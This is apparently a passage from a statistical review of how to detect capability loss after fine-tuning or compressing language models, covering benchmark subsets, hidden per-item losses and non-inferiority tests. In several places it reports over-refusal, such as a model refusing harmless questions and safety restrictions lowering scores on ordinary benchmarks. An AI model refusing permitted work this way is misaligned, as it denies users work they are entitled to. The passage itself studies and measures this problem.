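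This test comes closest to a check after fine-tuning, and its result is encouraging. However, it measured the error in each model's total score, not the error in the change from its base model. Also, fine-tuning for a specific field mainly adds or sharpens skills, whereas refusal training can make a model fail questions it could easily answer.

Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail easy items and pass hard ones. They suggest that major changes in architecture or pretraining data might cause this pattern, but do not mention safety training. They propose regularly updating the items and IRT values with results from newer models. For a safety-tuned model, the update would have to include models with similar safety training.

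### Models unlike the source models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from 50 items, using 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each. One experiment used a random three-quarters of the models as source models and estimated the scores of the rest. The other used the weaker half as source models and estimated the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

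| Method | Source models chosen at random | Source models weaker than those tested |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, simple average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For similar models, the most useful step was fitting a regression to predict the full score from answers on a subset. Selecting the items carefully added little. Keeping the best of 10,000 random subsets reduced the regression's error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points.

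The regression had large errors on stronger models because it was trained only on data from weaker ones. Even with 200 items, its error was still 11.1 points, while the error from simply averaging random items had fallen to 2.0.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each tested model was to the source models, using the rate at which two models get the same items right and wrong, adjusted for the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. The measure equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Estimation errors tended to be larger for less similar models under almost every method except the simple average of random items.

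The paper concludes that a simple average over random items beats every other method when it uses twice as many items. Its figures support this for the stronger models, where the average over 100 items had an error of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 items had an error of 4.0, but not for similar models, where the average over 100 items had an error of 3.3 points and regression on 50 items had an error of 2.9.

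Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found much the same with a newer method, mRMR++. It picks items that predict the full score well without duplicating one another, then uses a regression that also accounts for pairs of items. They used 30 source models and ran 10% of each benchmark. They tested weaker source models and, separately, left a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, out of the source data. The table again gives average errors in points.

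| Method | Similar source models | Weaker source models | Model family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Anchor Points | 3.8 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| Random items, simple average | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

When the source models were weaker than the tested models, random sampling beat every structured method except augmented inverse propensity weighting, and the uncertainty ranges of those two overlapped. When the tested models came from an unfamiliar family, mRMR++ was still the most accurate method. Accuracy fell far more when the tested models were outside the source models' range of ability than when they came from a different developer.

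This is fairly reassuring for capability checks, because a fine-tuned model usually stays within the source models' range of ability. Badly damaged models may be an exception. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao found that mRMR++ tends to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest, and they advise against using its subsets on models much worse or better than the source models. Overestimating a damaged model would hide part of its degradation.

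None of these three studies tested safety-tuned models as a group. Polo and colleagues chose models by field of specialisation, Zhang and colleagues divided them by accuracy, and Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao by accuracy and family. Many of the instruction-tuned models on public leaderboards have probably had some refusal training, but the studies did not separate them out or compare them with the same models before that training. It is therefore unknown how accurately these methods measure a drop caused by safety fine-tuning.

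### Augmented inverse propensity weighting

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) held up better because it uses predictions without relying on them to be right. It is one of the methods that predict a model's result on every item and then correct for the average error on a random subset. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from other areas of statistics. They use the results on the subset to fit a regression that predicts the new model's result on an item from the source models' results on the same item. With u for an actual result, g for a predicted one, N items in the benchmark and n in the subset,

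estimate = average of g over all N items + average of (u − g) over the n items run

If the predictions are ten points too high overall, they will also be about ten points too high on the random subset, so the second term removes the error, a correction p-IRT lacks. The method's name comes from surveys where some people are more likely to be sampled than others, so statisticians weight each response by the inverse of its probability of selection. In a random subset, every item is equally likely to be chosen, so the weights are equal.

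Poor predictions make AIPW less precise, but they do not steer it towards a wrong answer as the sample grows. The possible gain depends on the correlation ρ between predicted and actual results. Compared with a simple average of the same random items, AIPW can reduce the variance by up to

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

When the subset is a small part of the benchmark, a correlation of 0.5 can cut the variance by about 25% and the standard error by about 13%. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls by about 40%.

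Zhang and colleagues measured modest gains. With 50 items, AIPW reduced the average error by 30% for similar models and by 13% for stronger ones. With 200 items, the reductions were 12% and 2%. On ImageNet, a very large image-classification benchmark, AIPW with 50 items was more accurate on average than simply averaging the results of 100 items, but less accurate for the models that least resembled the source models.

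### When the base model's answers help

These studies may make the task look harder than it is, because a team that has run the base model on the whole benchmark can use that model's answers as the predictions. In the 70-to-67 example, the base and fine-tuned models have a similarity of 0.77 on Zhang and colleagues' measure.

The objection is largely right when the subset is random. A team that compares against only the base model's overall score would need about 1,930 random items to detect the three-point drop with 80% power. Subtracting the base model's answer on each item reduces this to about 865. Fitting a regression to the base model's answers, as AIPW does, reduces it slightly further, to about 785.

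This works only if fine-tuning changed few of the answers. In the same example, once more than about 22% of items change result, subtracting the base model's answers gives a less precise estimate than ignoring them. A regression avoids this problem by giving the base model's answers less weight as the two models diverge, but those answers then add little precision. Changes this frequent are most likely after aggressive unlearning or tampering. They can also occur when answers vary a lot between runs, or when the team tests the two models with different prompts.

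Even if a fine-tuned model closely resembles its base, the base model's answers show only which items it could answer before fine-tuning, not which ones fine-tuning will break. Full results from earlier safety-tuned versions of the same base might help predict this, since similar training may break similar items. A team could add those results to the regression, and AIPW would correct the predictions if the new version behaved differently. None of these studies tried this approach.

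The resemblance between the base and fine-tuned models also doesn't make a fixed set of representative items reliable. A team can measure the set's error on the base model and subtract it from the fine-tuned model's estimate, but this removes only the error the two models share. In the example of the 560 refused items, the set might estimate the base model's score perfectly, leaving no error to subtract, and still show a drop of one point instead of four.

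### Predicting benchmarks that nobody ran

Some researchers also predict a model's score on a benchmark it has not run. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the possible scores available. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation. Their method, BenchPress, estimates those numbers from a model's known scores and uses them to predict the missing ones. Its median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points, or 3.9 points when it started from a chosen set of five benchmarks.

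Predictions with these errors can give a rough idea of a new model's level, but the errors are larger than many of the losses a capability check needs to find. The errors for a base model and its fine-tuned version might partly cancel. But if both models get the same scores on the five starting benchmarks, BenchPress will predict the same scores for them on all the others, even if fine-tuning has ruined an ability that one of those other benchmarks tests.

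*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the text of models' stored answers as well as their scores. Its method compares models' answers to similar questions, so it works even when the models have not answered the same ones. Combined with a method like BenchPress, it predicted scores on tasks a model had not been run on, with an average error of about 10 points on one collection of benchmarks and 7 on another. Stored answers could reveal a change that is not visible in the scores, such as a new tendency to refuse, if some of the stored questions trigger it.

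Neither study tested whether its predictions can detect the effects of safety fine-tuning. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only one setting of each model because near-duplicates would have made prediction too easy. Their data therefore contain few comparisons between close versions. They also caution that a benchmark with a predictable score can still be worth running, since it can show where a model fails.

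## Losses that an average score conceals

A capability check can measure the change in average accuracy exactly and still miss a loss that matters to users. Gains on some items may cancel losses on others, or the loss may be confined to one small subject. Fine-tuning may also damage a skill the benchmark doesn't test, or make the model less consistent on questions it can still answer. Running more items of the same kind solves only some of these problems.

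### Gains that offset losses

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, because newly wrong answers are offset by newly correct ones. Most of the evidence comes from studies of compression, which makes a model smaller by storing its weights with less numerical precision. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) called the changed answers "flips" and found that compressed models usually scored within two points of the original, although the share of answers that flipped sometimes exceeded 5% and reached as high as 13.6%.

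Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, used published item-by-item results for 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median share of items that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In the 145 comparisons where the two accuracies were identical, the median share of changed items was still 7.2%. In the most extreme of these, which used 198 questions from one MMLU subject, the compressed model missed 34 questions that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed, so about a third of the results changed. Singh cautions that exact ties are more likely with so few items.

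Compression offers evidence about fine-tuning only by analogy. It rounds the weights, whereas fine-tuning pushes them towards a particular behaviour, so gains may offset less of the loss after fine-tuning. Updates from one model version to the next are somewhat closer to fine-tuning. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared versions of Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using repeated answers to separate real changes from noise. Average accuracy rose, but 21% of items for Llama and 28% for Qwen changed reliably, some for the better and some for the worse. Asking each question only once missed 42% of these items, and the paper recommends at least three answers per item.

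A damaged model can gain many items by luck, without any new ability. On a four-option question, any change to a right answer loses the item, while a random change to a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of gaining it. For a model with 70% accuracy, gains match losses only if wrong answers change at seven times the rate of right ones. This is possible because models tend to give their wrong answers lower probability, so those answers change more easily.

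*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates how many changes guessing would produce. A model that guesses evenly among four options gets one item right by luck for every three it gets wrong. In the 70-to-67 example, the base model gets 30% of items wrong, so it gets about 10% right by luck. The fine-tuned model gets 33% wrong, so chance would produce losses on about 3.3% of items (10% × 33%). The same calculation gives 3.3% for gains. Subtracting these from the observed 6.5% lost and 3.5% gained leaves 3.2% lost and 0.2% gained, so nearly all the gains could be luck. The method assumes that the two models guess independently. A base model and its fine-tuned version will often make the same guess, so the correction probably removes too much.

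A high changed-item rate does not by itself mean that a model is worse. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) makes this point about compressed reward models, which judge other models' answers. In one case, 3% of a model's decisions changed while its accuracy fell by a non-significant 0.34 points. But on some sets of deliberately misleading comparisons, 12% to 13% of decisions changed, compared with a few per cent on easy conversations.

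An average score can hide a loss in the ability a team wants to measure when gains from something else offset it. Suppose safety fine-tuning also teaches a model to follow the requested answer format, so it now passes 3% of items that it used to fail, but weakens its reasoning, so it now fails another 3% that it used to pass. The score stays the same, but someone who reads the model's answers directly benefits little from the better format and still gets weaker reasoning. A team can look for such patterns by reading the newly failed items separately from the newly passed ones.

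Identifying the items at risk beforehand is harder. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied lost items in six updates to open-weight models. The older model's low confidence explained only some of the losses, and fewer on harder tasks. Other signals predicted losses better on some kinds of task, but none was best on all of them. A short list of the base model's least confident answers would therefore miss many of the items lost in fine-tuning.

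### A loss confined to one subject

Suppose fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 30 points in a subject that makes up 1% of a benchmark, with no net effect elsewhere. Average accuracy falls by 0.3 points. If 10% of all items switch between correct and incorrect, detecting that drop requires roughly 87,000 items by the power formula, about six times as many as MMLU contains. A team that ran every item would see the 0.3-point drop but would have little reason to worry about it.

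Testing the subject directly takes far fewer items. If fine-tuning turns 35% of the subject's items from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the normal approximation gives about 27 items for 80% power. That estimate is a little low for such a small sample. With the exact McNemar test, 27 items give about 65% power, and 80% power takes about 35.

The table shows how the same 30-point loss would affect the average if the subject were larger, again with 10% of all items changing.

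| Subject's share of the benchmark | Drop in the average | Items needed to detect it in the average | Chance that 100 random items include none from the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 points | about 87,000 | 37% |
| 5% | 1.5 points | about 3,480 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 6 points | about 210 | practically zero |

The first row is not unusual. On average, each of MMLU's 57 subjects makes up less than 2% of the benchmark. If a subject makes up 1%, a random 100-item subset has a 37% chance of including no items from it and a 37% chance of including just one.

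A team that does not know which subjects were damaged has to test all of them. With 57 tests at the 5% level, about three would give a false alarm even if fine-tuning had no effect. Dividing the 5% threshold by 57 prevents most of these false alarms, but it raises the number of items needed per subject from 27 to about 60, or about 3,400 in all. The team can avoid much of this increase if it names in advance the subjects most likely to be damaged, such as chemistry and virology after refusal training, or the subjects closest to the removed material after unlearning.

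Popular shortened benchmarks omit entire subjects. *EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) found that the MMLU subset in tinyBenchmarks covers 46 of the 57 subjects and the one in metabench covers 37, with about 100 items in each subset. A random sample of 100 items would also miss some subjects. It would cover about 47 on average if all subjects were the same size, and fewer in MMLU, where sizes vary. The statistical estimates that accompany these subsets would not reveal a loss confined to a missing subject.

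Wang and colleagues propose choosing items that activate as many different neurons as possible inside a chosen model. On MMLU, they needed 2,082 items to activate 80% of the neurons that the full benchmark activates. That subset covered all 57 subjects with an average of 37 items each, which would be about enough for the exact test in the example if the items were spread evenly. A stratified sample of 100 items also covers every subject, but one or two items per subject are too few to distinguish a 30-point loss in that subject from chance.

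Their experiments also show that safety training can lower scores where few people would look for a loss. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose items for most benchmarks but replaced it on the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag because the model's safety restrictions had significantly reduced its performance there.

### A loss confined to one kind of question

Losses can also depend on the type of question, regardless of its subject. El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, compressed three models to 4-bit precision and tested them on 2,000 items from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Half the questions are ambiguous because the text gives too little evidence to choose either person, and the model should say so. In the other half, the text supplies the missing evidence. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

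| Model | All items | Ambiguous | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −4.5 | −9.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | −4.2 | −7.2 | −1.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B-IT | −7.1 | +0.3 | −14.4 |

Compression mainly hurt the two Qwen models' performance on ambiguous questions, but it hurt Gemma's only on unambiguous ones. The overall scores don't show this difference. Qwen users would need to watch for conclusions the evidence doesn't support, and Gemma users for answers that overlook evidence the model was given. On a related benchmark with images, compression raised Gemma's accuracy by 1.1 points, so a team that ran only that benchmark would have seen no damage.

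El Kady and colleagues also tested the uncompressed models on five different subsets containing half of each benchmark, and five containing about an eighth. Results varied more across the smaller subsets than the larger ones in all 18 comparisons, which covered three models, two benchmarks and three measures. For Qwen3-VL on the image benchmark, the standard deviation of accuracy rose from 0.8 to 2.9 points. Random sampling from a fixed benchmark would raise it by a factor of about 2.6, which accounts for most of the increase. The subsets shared items, so these figures describe only these particular draws.

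### Skills and formats outside the check

Sometimes a check has plenty of items but they test the wrong skill. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight reasoning models on about 2,700 chemistry questions, as ordinary fine-tuning rather than safety training. Such models write a reasoning trace before they answer, but the training examples contained only an explanation and an answer, with no separate trace. The researchers then tested each model on 256 chemistry questions, 256 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and 256 programming tasks from EvalPlus. They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, contained some text and was clearly separate from the answer. The table shows two of the models, each trained in its default format.

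| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Valid traces before | Valid traces after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 28.9% | 54.1% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.3% | 79.5% | 98.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, EvalPlus | 65.6% | 67.4% | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 23.8% | 19.9% | 83.6% | 59.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 96.5% | 41.4% | 99.6% | 44.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B, EvalPlus | 74.2% | 71.7% | 99.2% | 97.3% |

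EvalPlus alone would have shown little wrong with either model, although Olmo had lost more than half its score on GSM8K word problems. Adding more programming tasks would not have revealed this loss. Averaging the three benchmarks would have been even more misleading for Qwen, whose average rises by 3.7 points because its gain in chemistry outweighs its loss on GSM8K.

The contrast between GSM8K and EvalPlus held when the researchers tested Qwen on fresh subsets of 256 items. The rate of valid traces fell by 34.0 points on GSM8K, compared with 38.3 on the original subset, and by 4.7 points on EvalPlus, compared with 2.0. A few hundred items were therefore enough to find this loss if they came from GSM8K.

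When the fine-tuned models wrote a valid trace on GSM8K, Qwen still got 98% of the answers right and Olmo got 92%. So the models had largely kept their ability to reason but used it less often. Olmo usually stopped before finishing its reasoning. Small changes to training prevented much of the damage in Qwen. When Twist and colleagues stopped rewarding an empty reasoning section during training, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 96.5%. The same change helped Olmo less, and its accuracy still fell to 64.8%.

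Safety fine-tuning could cause a similar loss if its examples pair harmful requests with short refusals and no reasoning. This would fit the view that the safety tax arises when training examples differ from the model's own text. The experiment does not test whether safety fine-tuning has this effect, but it gives teams good reason to include a task that needs long reasoning when they check a reasoning model.

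The scoring program can hide or exaggerate a loss of format. In one experiment, Singh rescored the same GSM8K answers from a model with a different rule for extracting the final number, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Under a strict rule, a change in the layout of the answers may look like a loss of arithmetic, while a lenient rule may miss a change that would break software relying on the old layout. Scoring the same answers both ways separates the two problems without generating new answers.

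### Loss of consistency

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how dependably a model answers any particular question. A base model might always get the same 90% of items right and the other 10% wrong. If fine-tuning instead gives it an independent 90% chance of getting each item right on each try, its average accuracy is still 90%. But the share of items it gets right four times in a row falls from 90% to about 66%, because 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

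With one answer per item, this change would produce equal numbers of lost and gained items, about 9% each. Averaging many answers per item would only confirm that the two models have the same accuracy. A team that counted the items each model got right four times out of four would need about 42 items to detect the drop in consistency with 80% power. Real changes will rarely be this simple, but the example shows that a check that measures consistency can detect a loss of it with fairly few items.

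*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency in 18 recent models. It used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers calculated the chance that four of those six answers, picked at random, would all be right. One mistake in six lowers accuracy on a question to 83% but this chance to 33%. To pass a family, a model has to get all 16 answers right, four for each variant.

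The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but passed only 86% of families on average. Differences between models were also larger on families. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on families. About half of the failed families came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right. These scores are probably lower than they would be on typical easy questions, because the test includes only questions that at least one model failed during development.

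Kelly and colleagues compared different models, not the same model before and after fine-tuning. Their closest comparison ran the same model with more or less reasoning. At low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 35% of families, compared with 68% at its highest setting, although it could still get at least one answer right in nearly every family. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the same change cut the pass rate on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 98% to 55% but barely affected visual tasks. Fine-tuning that makes a model reason less might similarly make it less consistent on problems it can still solve.

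Occasional refusals have a similar effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6% of tries, and every refusal was to a harmless question. Kelly and colleagues calculate that these refusals lowered its family pass rate from 67.4% to 63.0%. A user who runs a task hundreds of times a day would notice refusals that hardly change a benchmark average.

### Broader suites and subsets that preserve groups

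One response to these problems is to test more widely. Several benchmarks together would have revealed the reasoning loss in Qwen and Olmo, even with 256 items per benchmark. This works best when the team reports each score separately, since an average across benchmarks can hide a loss just as an average across items can. Some losses are too minor to justify more testing. A developer of a coding assistant may reasonably accept a worse score in moral philosophy, as long as the team knows about the loss and tells users.

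Better subsets can help too. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, propose a method called DiagAnchor that keeps track of groups within a benchmark. It works in two stages:

1. Sort the items into up to 35 groups by the ability they test. Give every group at least one item if the budget allows, and share out the rest so that small groups get more than their proportional share. Within each group, pick items that represent different patterns of answers among the source models.
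2. Run the new model on those items. Predict its other answers from the source models that agree with it most, then correct each prediction by the error on a similar item that the new model did answer.

The researchers measured how often each method identified a model's three weakest groups on eight multilingual benchmarks. A random 10% of the items ranked whole models almost as the full benchmarks did, with a correlation of 0.94, but identified only 41% of the weakest groups. A random sample stratified by group identified 57%, and DiagAnchor identified 72%. Stratifying therefore gives about half of DiagAnchor's improvement over the simple random sample. It also needs no source models, which is useful when safety training may have given a model an unfamiliar pattern of answers.

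DiagAnchor's advantage shrinks as the item budget gets smaller. With 1% of the items, it found slightly fewer weak groups than Anchor Points did. Liu and colleagues say they have not established whether DiagAnchor works for models very different from the source models. It also covers only the groups that someone has defined, so it may miss refusals spread thinly across many groups.

The groups that fine-tuning damages are also not necessarily the model's weakest. A group whose score falls from 90% to 60% may still be one of the model's stronger ones. To find that drop, a team has to compare each group's score before and after fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues did not test how well their subsets support that comparison.

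## What evidence would show that capability was retained

Well-chosen items make a loss easier to find. A team that finds no loss still has to show that any loss it missed is small, which requires a different test from the significance tests described so far.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test assumes that fine-tuning made no difference, so a check with too few items can miss a real drop and make the capability look retained. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the capability dropped by at least a retention margin, which is the largest drop the team will still count as retention. The team sets this margin before testing and can claim retention only if the results contradict the assumption. Using too few items therefore makes retention harder to claim.

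The margin cannot be zero. *Making 'null effects' informative* notes that no statistical procedure can confirm that two groups differ by exactly zero without measuring the whole population.

To run the test, the team adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed drop. This gives a one-sided 95% upper bound, which lies above the true drop in about 95% of samples. If the bound is below the margin, the fine-tuned model passes.

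An equivalence test also rules out a large gain. The usual method is called two one-sided tests (TOST). *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a neuroscience study that uses it, traces it to drug research, where it can test whether a cheaper drug performs as well as an existing one. In a capability check, it works as follows:

1. Fix the retention margin before looking at any results.
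2. Run both models on the same items, and calculate the observed drop and its standard error from the lost and gained items.
3. Subtract the drop from the margin and divide by the standard error. A result above 1.645 rules out a true drop as large as the margin.
4. Add the drop to the margin and divide by the standard error. A result above 1.645 rules out a true gain as large as the margin.
5. Declare the models equivalent only if both tests succeed. This happens when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between a loss and a gain of that size.

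A non-inferiority test uses only the first three steps and is enough for most retention claims, because a gain in capability is rarely a concern. The two-sided version suits a claim that capability did not change in either direction, for example when researchers want to attribute a model's misbehaviour to its disposition alone.

A model can show a statistically significant drop in accuracy and still pass. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct that stores some intermediate results at lower precision. Its accuracy fell by 0.79 points over 25,282 items, with a standard error of 0.19. This drop is highly significant, but its upper confidence bound is about 1.1 points, so the model would pass a check that requires a drop of less than two points.

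*Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026) used both a difference test and a non-inferiority test to evaluate a method that shortens users' prompts before a model reads them. Answers to the shortened prompts scored slightly lower, but the difference was not significant (p = 21%). That result alone would have been weak evidence that quality was retained. The non-inferiority test used a margin, fixed in advance, of one point on a 15-point scale. Its p-value of 1% is direct evidence that the loss was smaller than one point.

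### How many items a retention claim needs

Suppose a team runs 100 items and finds that the model lost five and gained five. The observed drop is zero. The formula for paired answers gives a standard error of the square root of 0.10/100, or 3.16 points, so the upper bound on the drop is 5.2 points. The check rules out only drops larger than that, so the model narrowly fails if the allowed margin is five points.

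A model with no true loss can still show a drop by chance, so the team needs enough items to allow for bad luck. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the model passes, the number is

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × variance per item / (margin − true drop)²

The table applies this formula at a changed-item rate of 10%.

| Retention margin | Items for non-inferiority, no true drop | Items for non-inferiority, true drop half the margin | Items for two-sided equivalence, no true drop |
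|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 248 | about 980 | about 340 |
| 3 points | 687 | about 2,740 | about 950 |
| 2 points | 1,546 | about 6,180 | about 2,140 |
| 1 point | 6,183 | about 24,700 | about 8,560 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed, and so does a true drop of half the margin. A two-sided equivalence test needs about 39% more items than a non-inferiority test because sampling error in either direction can make it fail. To keep the total risk of failure at 20%, each direction can have only a 10% risk, so 1.28 replaces 0.84 in the formula.

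Singh published tables of the number of items needed for equivalence tests, but calculated them with 0.84, the z-value for 80% power in a one-sided test. The item counts are correct for non-inferiority tests but give only about 60% power for two-sided equivalence tests. At the median rates of changed items that Singh found among compressed models, a two-point margin requires 749 items from GPQA, 1,184 from GSM8K and 2,164 from MMLU. GPQA's main set has only 448 items, enough for a margin of about 2.6 points.

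These figures apply to claims about the wider population of similar questions. A team that claims only that the score on a fixed benchmark held up can use a smaller sample by correcting for sampling from a finite set. For a random subset of MMLU's roughly 14,000 items, the correction reduces the required sample from 1,546 items to about 1,390.

Many published comparisons are too small to show whether capability was retained. Singh tested the 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals for both equivalence and difference. About 7% passed the equivalence test with a two-point margin, 23% showed a significant difference, and a few did both, which left 71% that did neither.

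### Setting the retention margin

Statistics cannot determine how much capability loss is acceptable. The people who will rely on the model are best placed to judge, because the loss will affect them. Researchers who propose a method have an incentive to choose a wide margin of acceptable loss, since this makes the method more likely to pass and requires fewer test items. Fixing the margin before testing prevents them from adjusting it to fit the result, although it can still be too wide.

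One way to choose a margin, used in medicine, is to find the smallest difference that matters to patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a 100-millimetre scale on which patients with lower back pain mark how much it hurts. Researchers treat nine millimetres as the smallest important difference because that is where patients start to say they feel slightly better rather than the same. For a language model, the equivalent is the point at which users notice or suffer from extra mistakes. If a customer-service model answers 50,000 questions a day, a drop of two percentage points in accuracy on similar questions means about 1,000 more wrong answers a day.

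A team can also compare the margin with the gap between the base model and alternative models. If a cheaper model scores three points below the base model, a fine-tuned model could pass with a three-point margin while scoring no better than the cheaper one. The margin should also reflect how far the base model scores above guessing. On a four-option test, a base model with 30% accuracy is only five points above chance, so a two-point drop would remove 40% of its measured advantage over guessing.

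Some language researchers base the margin on variation in human judgements. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allowed a difference of three points on a 100-point quality scale, which was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between annotators. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tested whether a language model could replace a human annotator, and set the margin as a fraction of the variation among the humans. These choices are easy to explain, but a small change in the average can still matter to people who disagree widely about single answers.

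Margins also need a fixed baseline. If a developer fine-tunes a model five times and each round lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, every round could pass a test that allows a two-point drop from the previous version, yet the total loss would be 7.5 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that its own bounds do not limit this gradual accumulation. Comparing every version with the original base model would reveal the total loss.

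### The objection that any margin is arbitrary

A margin of 2 points, which counts a loss of 1.9 as retention but not a loss of 2.1, is open to question because often no theory or earlier result supports the exact cutoff. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggested that a lack of guidance on setting margins was one reason equivalence testing had not caught on in psychology. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, found no clear substantive basis for its margin and used a small standardised difference instead. El Kady and colleagues declined to set a universal margin for their tests of bias benchmarks because the acceptable change depends on the application.

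The objection is a good reason not to impose one margin on every model, but researchers who set no margin still have to judge how much loss is acceptable. If they describe a 1.5-point drop as minimal, they have made that judgement without telling readers what the limit is.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by reporting the upper bound on the loss. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report on their own computation, gives the tightest margin its results support instead of choosing one. In the 100-item example, that would be 5.2 points. Readers who can accept a six-point loss could use the model, while those who can accept only two points would know that the check was too small to rule out a larger loss.

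A bound calculated this way is a measurement and does not justify the word "equivalent". *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* makes this distinction for its own results. In one comparison with 33 observations, the bound was 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper classifies the result as inconclusive because no sensible margin would be that wide.

Testing several margins can also help, but only if some are stricter than the main one. *Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* repeated its test with a margin of 1.5 points as a robustness check. Any result that passes at one point also passes at 1.5, so the repeat added no evidence.

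### Designing the comparison

Both models should answer the same items with the same prompts and scoring rules, preferably on the same hardware. Collecting several answers per item can reduce the number of items needed. If the changed-item rate is 10% and two runs of the base model differ on 8% of items, most of the noise comes from the answers rather than the choice of items. In that case, if both models are equally random, collecting four answers per item would cut the number of items needed for a two-point margin from 1,546 to about 620. The total number of answers would rise by about 60%, so this is most useful when items are scarce.

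A team should also test more items where it expects damage, such as chemistry after refusal training. Suppose fine-tuning changes 18% of results in one half of a benchmark and 2% in the other, for an overall rate of 10%. Taking three-quarters of the sample from the first half reduces the number of items needed from 1,546 to about 1,240. To estimate the overall drop correctly, the team must weight each result by the inverse of that item's chance of selection.

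Kübler and colleagues propose leaving out stable items, whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a base model ten times on MMLU-Pro with slight randomness in its answers, and 5,604 of the 12,032 items gave the same result every time. The remaining items accounted for 86% and 89% of the changes caused by two kinds of compression. This method works well for finding damage from compression, but refusal training could make the model fail questions that the base model always answers correctly. A retention claim covers the whole benchmark, so it needs results from stable items too, and testing a small sample of them is safer than removing them.

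If a team claims that capability survived in each of several subjects, the model has to pass a separate test in each one. The 5% threshold needs no adjustment for the number of tests, because the team can make a false claim only if the model passes the test in a damaged subject. But with five independent subjects and 80% power in each, an undamaged model passes all five tests only 33% of the time. Restoring 80% power overall takes about 1.8 times as many items per subject.

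### Screening first and stopping early

Screening candidates with a small check first can save a lot of computation. Suppose a team has 20 candidates, of which 15 have lost ten points and five have lost nothing. It tests each on 200 items and discards any with an observed drop of more than five points. An undamaged model with a changed-item rate of 10% fails this screen about 1% of the time. A damaged model with 12% lost and 2% gained items fails about 97% of the time. If the team then extends the check to 1,546 items for the models that pass, the candidates produce about 11,000 answers in total, compared with about 31,000 for a full check of all 20.

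Choosing the best of several candidates makes false claims of retention more likely. If 20 methods each had a true drop equal to the margin and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 64%. The team should therefore choose one candidate first and then test it on items not used to choose it. Stopping early because a model looks bad does not make false claims more likely, since it only removes chances to pass.

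Stopping a test early because the model seems to be doing well also causes errors. If the true drop equals the margin, a team that checks the results after each 20% of the items and stops as soon as the model passes will wrongly claim retention about 13% of the time, instead of 5%. Using a 1% threshold at each of the five planned checks keeps that rate at or below 5%.

Other methods stay valid however often the team looks at the results, because they use a stricter cutoff that allows for every possible stopping point. The stricter cutoff also makes differences harder to detect. In Kotawala's analysis of leaderboards, it was roughly double the usual threshold and left one more pair of MMLU-Pro models unresolved. When a full check takes only a few thousand answers, fixing the number of items in advance is usually simpler.

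### Controls with known answers

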